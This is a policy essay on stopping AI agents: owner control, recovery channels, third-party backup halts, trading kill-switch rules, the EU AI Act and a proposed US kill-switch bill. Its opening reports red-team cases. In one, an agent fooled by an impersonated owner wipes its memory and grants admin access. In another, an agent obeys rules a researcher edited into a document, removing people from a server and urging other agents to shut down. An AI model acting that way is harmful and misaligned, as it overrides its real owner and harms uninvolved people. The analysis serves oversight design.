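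*Agents of Chaos* reports that agents did most of what strangers asked if the request didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails. Another researcher pretended to be an agent's owner. The agent detected the impersonation in a conversation where it had already dealt with the researcher, but was fooled in a new private conversation. It then accepted an order to shut down, wiped the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

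A third researcher persuaded an agent to follow rules in a document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added rules, and the agent followed them by removing people from the chat server and trying to talk other agents into shutting down. An intruder can therefore use one agent to stop others whose owners have done nothing wrong.

A real owner can sometimes put things right quickly. In another test, a researcher correctly complained that an agent had named people in a public post without their consent, and rejected every remedy it offered. The agent eventually agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people. More than an hour later, its owner said that the server belonged to the agent and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. The agent replied that it would stay.

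These cases show that such failures can happen but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for single examples and used early software with few restrictions. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the agents also refused many other attacks. Some of the failures are simple to fix. For example, the agent would have caught this impostor if it had checked the owner's permanent account number instead of the display name. Shapira and colleagues warn that this is harder for agents that work across many services, where there may be no permanent number to check.

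An intruder who gets into the owner's account will usually try to lock the owner out by changing the password, removing the phone number and ending every open session, much as TEE_HEE did to lock out its creators. When the real owner then tries to stop the agent, the system treats them as unauthorized and refuses. Strong security on the stop command makes this worse, because it now helps the intruder keep the owner out.

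The intruder may also want to stop the agent. A rival could halt the cafés' purchasing agent on the morning of a festival, and a burglar could halt an agent that watches the security cameras. A blackmailer could halt all of a company's agents and demand money to restart them. An owner can limit the damage by using separate credentials for stopping the agent, restarting it, spending money and changing who is in charge. Somebody who stole only the credential for stopping the agent could then interrupt its work but couldn't spend the owner's money.

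A separate *recovery channel* lets the owner regain access by proving ownership without going through the agent or the usual account. The café company might keep a hardware key in a safe and register it with its bank and the agent's supplier. If an intruder changes the password, a director can use the key to freeze the agent and the account until the company has worked out who should have access.

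The channel has to be independent of the agent. Many services send password-reset links by email, and if the cafés' agent manages the company's email, an intruder who controls the agent will receive those links. The intruder must also be unable to remove the key quickly. The supplier could notify the old contact immediately of any requested change to the recovery details and delay the change by three days, similar to the waiting period in Hu and Fangting's design. An intruder who got in on Monday morning could not disable the key before Thursday, and the company would know by Monday afternoon.

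Every additional way in gives attackers another target, so it is better if the recovery key can only freeze activity. Then a thief who found the key in the safe could interrupt the cafés' orders but couldn't place any.

### Owners who could stop the agent and don't

A recovery channel does not help against a complicit owner, who already has full control, and neither does authority that lapses unless renewed, because the owner will renew it on time. Some complicit owners merely look away, like the operator of MJ Rathbun, who answered an angry reaction with a note about professionalism. Others read the complaints and keep the profits. The most complicit owners set the agent up to do the harm.

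An owner who ignores the harm their agent does may well stop it after one firm letter, or once a court might make them pay. An owner who directs the harm has already weighed the risks and decided to go ahead, so a stop that only the owner can use does nothing to protect the victims, even if it works perfectly.

In the documented cases where the owner was complicit, someone other than the owner intervened. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it suspected of working for the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of targets at about thirty. The people running the agent wanted it to continue, but Anthropic banned their accounts.

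OpenAI has likewise banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. Such a campaign might hire local staff who don't know what they are part of. Its leaders would then be complicit, but most of the people an outsider could phone would be honest. Influence campaigns may use a model only to write text, so these bans are better evidence of what a model's supplier can do than of how agents behave.

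In both cases the supplier had a stop that the customer didn't control, and used it against the customer's wishes. This is fairly direct evidence against leaving the stop with the owner alone, but it is incomplete, because the accounts come from the companies themselves and cover only operations they caught. The bans also came after some of the harm, and couldn't undo the publication of anything the campaigns had already put out.

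A banned customer can also switch to another model. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used models from two companies against several Mexican government bodies. If one company had banned that person, they could still have used the other company's models. An owner who runs a freely available model on their own computers has no supplier to ban them.

### When an outsider can't tell which it is

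The rival café with hundreds of fake bookings knows none of this background. Chocron and colleagues observe that the victims of a badly configured agent, a hijacked one and a malicious one face the same problem, which is that they can see what the agent does but not who owns it. The model's supplier has a record of every request and the account behind it, but cannot see the harm.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link an agent to its session in the model supplier's records. The police or another authorised body place a distinctive phrase, such as an invented product code, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the phrase to its model, and the supplier searches a few minutes of its records for it. In tests, this identified the right session almost every time when nobody was trying to avoid it. For owners who filter what their agent reads, the researchers hide the signal in information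 the agent needs for its task, so that removing it spoils the agent's work. The method doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model themselves.

A successful search produces an account, which could still belong to a dead baker, a victim of theft or a criminal. Writing to the owner may not settle the matter either:

| Reply | If the owner is absent | If an intruder has control | If the owner is complicit |
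|---|---|---|---|
| None | Likely | Likely, if the intruder reads the messages | Likely, if the owner is playing for time |
| "All is well, leave it running" | Possible, if the agent answers the owner's mail | Likely, if the intruder answers | Likely |
| "That isn't me, please stop it" | Unlikely | Likely, if the message reaches the real owner | Possible, as an excuse |

Each reply in the table has more than one possible explanation, and an owner who doesn't answer may just be asleep. Better evidence, such as login records or a visit to the owner's office, takes hours or days to collect. The fake bookings continue in the meantime, so the response has to make sense before anyone knows the cause.

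A limited, temporary pause fits that description. Whoever imposes it blocks the harmful activity, here the bookings, and leaves the milk orders alone. They preserve the agent's records in case an intruder or a guilty owner tries to delete them, and freeze changes to the account's password, recovery details and ownership. They then contact the owner by at least two routes, one of which doesn't go through the agent or the account.

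The pause ends when an identifiable person proves ownership through the recovery channel and accepts responsibility for what the agent does next. If the owner is dead, the pause lasts until an executor takes over or the authority lapses. If an intruder has stolen the owner's password, only the real owner can pass this test and get the agent back. A complicit owner can pass it too, but only by giving up their anonymity and the excuse that they didn't know. If the fake bookings start again, nobody needs to establish the cause before stopping the agent permanently.

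Honest owners will sometimes lose a night's work to a pause they didn't need. Even an owner can misjudge an agent, as when one in *Agents of Chaos* panicked and took an agent down because a conversation seemed endless, though a person had been prompting it every few messages. An outsider will know less than that owner did, so the risk of such mistakes is a strong reason to make the pause narrow and easy to reverse. But the owner can't be the only one able to impose it, because the pause is for cases where the owner is missing, locked out or unwilling.

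## Giving someone else a backup power to stop the agent

The argument's fifth premise is that giving anyone besides the owner the power to stop the agent would do more harm than good. US stock market regulators had to judge a similar claim in 2010, when investment firms were sending orders to exchanges by computer under their brokers' names.

### Trading under a broker's name

A hedge fund that isn't a member of an exchange needs a broker to trade there. Each order carries the broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for it, even if someone else wrote the program that sent it. By 2010, some brokers let customers use this identifier. With *direct market access*, the customer's orders pass through the broker's computers on the way to the exchange, while with *sponsored access* they bypass those computers. Sponsored access is "naked" if nothing checks the orders before they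 reach the exchange.

Customers had good reasons to want naked access, since it was fast and cheap and kept their trading strategies private. But the SEC found that some brokers relied only on their customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. A broker might not know what its customers were trading under its name, and might be unable to stop them. In effect, only the customer could stop the trading, as recommended in premise 5, and everyone else had to trust the customer to do so.

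The SEC ended this arrangement with Rule 15c3-5, which brokers had to follow from July 2011. The rule requires a broker's systems to check every order before it reaches the exchange, and to block any that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker can't rely on its customer's software to satisfy the rule. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

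As one narrow exception, a broker may hand specific controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker, if it reasonably concludes that the customer can apply them better because of its closer relationship with the person placing the order. A small broker might know, for instance, that one of its clients may not trade a particular share. The exception reflects the best argument for owner control, which is that people close to a decision know more about it, but it covers only firms that the SEC also supervises, so an ordinary hedge fund doesn't qualify.

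Nearly all of the 47 letters the SEC received about its proposal supported the general aim, and some came from brokers, who would have to run the controls. This is fairly good evidence that premise 5 is false in the stock market. But brokers were unusually well suited to the job, because they were already responsible for every order that carried their identifier. The rule also creates no second holder when a broker runs the faulty program itself, as Knight Capital did in 2012.

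### Several stops for the same order

European rules go further and require a stop mechanism in several places. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, a firm that trades by computer must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses. The regulation calls this *kill functionality*. The firm must also know which program, trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one program and leave the others running. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, calls an effective kill function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

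Firms that give clients direct access to a trading venue need a stop too. According to Better Regulation's *Article 21 Specifications for the systems of DEA providers*, such a firm must be able to halt the orders its clients send. The venue has its own kill function under a companion regulation, 2017/584, whose text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library. It must be able to cancel a firm's unexecuted orders in three situations:

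- The firm asks it to, because a technical fault prevents the firm from cancelling the orders itself.
- The venue's list of open orders contains duplicates that somebody sent by mistake.
- The venue or a regulator has suspended the firm.

The list covers several ways an owner's stop can fail. If a firm's own control breaks, it can ask the venue for help. If the venue spots duplicate orders, it can cancel them before the firm notices the fault. After a suspension, the venue can cancel orders that the firm would rather keep.

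The firm must still have its own power to stop the program, even though the venue has one. It must also make sure venues and regulators can reach its monitoring staff at all times, and must test its contact procedures for nights and weekends. The trader in charge must watch the program, and so must someone who doesn't answer to that trader. Venues must publish their policies on suspending firms and cancelling orders, including how they settle disputes.

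Firms in Europe have traded under these rules since 2018, so a fast, competitive business can evidently operate with a second stop. The rules still need supervision to work. In a briefing for national regulators, ESMA (2026) focused on areas where their practice had diverged, including the checks firms run on orders before sending them.

### What is different about AI agents

An exchange can insist that every order come through a member, but AI agents often have no licensed intermediary of this kind. The cafés' purchasing agent deals directly with forty sellers, and no single company sees everything it does. If it began making hundreds of fake bookings at a rival café, several companies could interrupt it, each in a different way:

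| Possible holder | What it can block | Effect on the cafés' other business |
|---|---|---|
| Booking site | The agent's bookings on that site | None |
| Card company | Purchases, but not bookings that need no deposit | Supplies bought with that card stop |
| Hosting company | The agent's program | All the agent's buying stops |
| Model's supplier | The agent's use of the model | All the agent's buying stops until the contractor switches to another model |

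The booking site is the best choice to hold the backup power here. But unlike a broker, which is responsible for its customers' orders, a booking site may lose nothing when a customer's agent harms a restaurant, and might even earn a fee on each booking. A law that gave such companies a backup power would probably also have to give them some duty to use it.

AI agents also lack a common identifier. Every order on an exchange carries a code that leads to a responsible firm, but a fake booking has only a name and an email address, which the agent can invent. The police can sometimes trace an agent through its model's supplier, as Chocron and colleagues showed, but a booking site can't do that by itself. If the site can't tell the agent's bookings from those of real diners, it can stop the agent only by refusing every booking.

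Finally, many of the harms are not financial losses. An exchange's computer can check the price and size of an order against a limit, but there is no such limit for deciding whether a café review is fake or a blog post is defamatory. Even the people who read the attack on Scott Shambaugh disagreed about it. Backup halts are therefore easier to justify for things a computer can count, such as bookings, messages and payments, than for posts that somebody has to read before deciding whether to take them down.

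### Mistaken stops

The most obvious objection to a backup halt is that outsiders will stop the wrong agents. Harmful agents are probably a small minority, so even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a payment company watches 100,000 agents, and 100 of them are doing serious harm that their owners won't stop. If the company's test detects 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would halt 90 harmful agents and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten halts would be mistakes.

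That doesn't yet show that the halts do more harm than good, because a correct halt may be worth much more than a mistaken one costs:

*net benefit = correct halts × harm each prevents − mistaken halts × cost of each*

If a correct halt prevents £5,000 of harm and a mistaken one costs £300, the company does about £150,000 more good than harm. If a mistaken halt costs £600 instead, it does about £150,000 more harm than good. Premise 5 is false in the first case and true in the second, although the test is equally accurate in both.

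The holder can reduce mistaken halts by asking owners first. If four in five wrongly flagged owners quickly clear up the misunderstanding, mistaken halts fall from 999 to about 200. Even if each mistake costs £600, the halts would then do about £330,000 more good than harm. These numbers are invented, and the benefit would be smaller if harmful agents kept running while their owners made up excuses. The holder should therefore accept only explanations it can check, such as a signed catering contract. Blocking one kind of action instead of the whole agent would also make each mistake cheaper.

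### Pressure from rivals and governments

Someone who can stop an agent can also stop it for bad reasons. A rival might send a payment company false complaints about the cafés' agent during the busiest week of the year. A company that sells its own shopping agent might find faults in everyone else's. Zhang and Xu's work on delegation suggests that owners would invest less in their agents if they expected this. A government could pressure a model's supplier to cut off a newspaper or a protest group.

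Rules can do a fairly good job of preventing rivals from misusing a backup power. The person who complains shouldn't be the one who decides whether to stop the agent, and a company shouldn't hold a backup power over agents that compete with its own. The rules could also make people who file false complaints pay for the business lost.

Governments are harder to restrain, since they write the rules. The best reply to this concern is that they can already stop AI systems, and may do so by stretching laws meant for something else. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the US Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. An export law is unlikely to include a good test for when a model is dangerous enough to shut down or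 safe enough to restart. A law written for the purpose could include both tests and let a court check whether they were met.

This reply works only if the new power replaces the improvised ones. Lieu's own bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would add a shutdown power but leave export law unchanged. A government that disliked the new law's safeguards could still use export law instead.

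### Half-finished transactions

An outsider could also stop the agent at a bad moment. The cafés' agent might have sold the old espresso machines and be about to buy their replacements. Or it might have paid a £2,000 deposit that the café company will lose unless the agent pays the balance by noon. The café company could work around either problem, but the payment company wouldn't know about it.

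Trading firms face the same problem. The European Commission's regulation requires them to be able to shut a program down without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. Owners of AI agents could prepare similarly. The café company could register a short closing list naming a person to call and the payments that anyone halting the agent should let through. Whoever halted the agent would then block new purchases but allow payment of the balance on the espresso machines.

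A dishonest owner might put harmful actions on the closing list, so the list should cover only debts to named sellers, up to a fixed amount. Many owners will also forget to write a list, and the holder will then have to guess. A serious enough harm can justify a halt even if the owner loses a deposit.

The objection is much stronger against shutting down a whole model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that government shutdown orders raise concerns about business continuity. If 10,000 companies' agents depend on one model, stopping it could interrupt all those companies' transactions at once, though nearly all of them are harmless. The supplier should first try suspending the one account causing the harm.

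### Owners who take less care

An owner may also watch an agent less closely if somebody else is watching it. Suppose the café company pays £400 a year for a monitoring program that saves it £1,000 a year in wasted orders. If an outside holder would prevent 70% of that waste anyway, the program saves the company only £300, so the company cancels it.

If the company bore all the losses, cancelling the program wouldn't matter much, because the company would save £400 and lose £300. But suppose the program also prevented £1,000 a year of harm to other people, and the outside holder again prevented only 70% of it. Cancelling the program would then save the company £400, but cost it £300 and cost other people another £300.

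The remedy is to keep the owner responsible. European trading venues have their own kill functions, but trading firms must still maintain theirs. An owner could also pay a charge each time an outsider justifiably stops the agent. If the café company expected one such halt every two years without its monitoring program, a charge above £200 would make the program worth buying again.

If an owner, a card company and a model's supplier can all stop the agent, each might also wait, assuming that another is already acting. OpenAI similarly relied on an automatic stop that failed in September 2026. The law can reduce the risk of waiting by naming one backup holder for each kind of harm and requiring a record of who received each alert. That would also keep much of the clear responsibility that makes sole control by the owner attractive.

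### Conditions for a backup halt

These objections are serious, but most of them apply to an outsider with an unlimited power to halt agents. A backup power would be much easier to defend if it had five conditions:

1. The holder publishes a trigger in advance, so that neither a rival nor an official can invent one.
2. The holder contacts the owner first if there is time.
3. The holder uses the narrowest stop that works.
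4. The stop ends after a fixed time unless somebody renews it for stated reasons.
5. Somebody independent reviews the stop afterwards and can award compensation.

Suppose that at 9:00 the cafés' purchasing agent starts making fake bookings at the rival café. The booking site has a published rule that it will question any account that books more than 20 tables at one restaurant in an hour. The agent passes that limit at 9:30. The site marks the account's bookings as provisional, which lets the rival give the tables to other customers. The site then messages two contacts that the company registered when it opened the account, including a phone whose messages the agent can't read, and asks for a reply within 15 minutes.

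An honest explanation would be easy to check. The company might be catering for a festival and have arranged for the rival to feed 80 of the staff. The rival could confirm this in one phone call, and the site wouldn't need to stop anything.

If nobody replies by 9:45, the site blocks new bookings from the account, but the agent can still order milk. Because this costs an innocent owner so little, the site can act on fairly weak evidence. The site can use the same rule as the café manager's for stopping her own agent. If the block would cost an innocent company £20 and another hour of fake bookings would cost the rival £180, the site should act if it thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the bookings are fake. If the only way to stop the agent were to suspend the company's account with the model's supplier, at a cost of £600, the site should wait until it was about 77% sure.

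Blocking the agent's account is the narrowest way to stop it, but this does little if the agent opens new accounts under false names. The site may then have to ask the model's supplier to step in. By then it also has stronger evidence that something is wrong, because an agent booking a real festival meal has no reason to use false names.

The block ends at 9:45 the next morning unless a second member of the site's staff renews it in writing. A time limit requires the holder to act to continue the stop, just as an expiring mandate requires the owner to act to renew the agent's authority. The right length depends on how quickly somebody can investigate. A one-hour limit would let a harmful agent start again before anyone had looked at it, while a three-month limit could ruin an innocent business.

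Afterwards, an independent reviewer could order the site to pay the company's £20 if the site had ignored its own rule. The site would also publish how many accounts it had blocked and how many of those blocks reviewers had overturned. If most of the blocks were mistakes, the site should raise its trigger above 20 tables. These figures would be more useful for judging premise 5 than any invented example, because they would show how often outsiders stop the wrong agent.

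There is less time to warn the owner before stopping a fast agent. The advertising agent would spend another $7,200 during a 15-minute wait, so whoever holds the backup power over it should pause it and message the owner at the same time. A small booking site would struggle to have staff on call at 3:00 in the morning, but it could automatically mark suspicious bookings as provisional overnight and let staff decide whether to block the account when they arrive at work.

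### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly tries to make the owner's stop work better. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier of such a system must give the people overseeing it a "stop" button or a similar way to interrupt it. The system must then halt in a safe state, which should help with half-finished transactions.

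The Act also gives owners a duty to stop their system in some cases. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to tell the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. This duty would support premise 3 by giving owners who profit from the harm a reason to stop, but it still relies on them to recognise the danger and report it.

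Neither duty applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but a regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

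Many ordinary agents will fall outside these duties even then. The cafés' purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, although an agent that assigns shifts based on individual employees' behaviour might. People who use AI for purely personal activities don't have the duties of a business user, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so the Act would probably have required nothing of a hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator.

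The European Commission's *Article 79* gives public authorities a backup power. If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the AI Act's rules, it can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

This procedure suits a faulty product better than a runaway agent. An authority can set a much shorter deadline, but it has to evaluate the system first. If the process took three weeks, the advertising agent could spend $14.5 million in that time.

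### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a faster way for public authorities to stop the largest AI systems. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The café company and its contractor would be far below that figure, but the supplier of their model might well be above it.

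The bill would require the companies it covers to be able to shut down their systems and suspend individual accounts. If a "covered incident" occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do either, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Defying such an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

The bill meets some of the five conditions better than others, and its weak points differ from those of the EU procedure:

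| Condition | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules |
| Notice first | None required before the order | The company gets up to 15 working days to act |
| Narrowest stop | Action in proportion to the incident, which may mean suspending one account | Correction, withdrawal or recall, then a restriction or ban |
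| Time limit | None | No fixed limit |
| Review | A petition to the Secretary, then a federal court | Other EU countries and the Commission can object |

Only parts of the trigger are precise. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That definition sets no minimum harm, so read literally it might cover an agent that books the wrong restaurant. The requirement of a proportionate response would limit what the government could do in such a minor case, but a clearer trigger would be a better safeguard.

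The order's lack of a time limit is a more serious weakness. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the order stays in force while the company waits. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill doesn't make the order lapse, even if the case takes a year. An order that expired after two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it would be harder to misuse.

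The bill would affect ordinary owners through their suppliers. A supplier would have to be able to suspend any account that it or the Secretary identified as likely to cause a covered incident, break the law or breach the supplier's own terms. This could help against some complicit owners, such as those who use an agent for fraud. But the Secretary could issue emergency orders only for a covered incident, and most fraud would not be one. An order to a supplier also couldn't stop an owner who runs the model themselves.

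The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that its sponsors cite to support it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The government would have had to argue that the incident stopped being a test once the agents reached another company's computers.

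Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. By then Lieu will chair the House Democratic caucus, which may improve the bill's chances in the next Congress.
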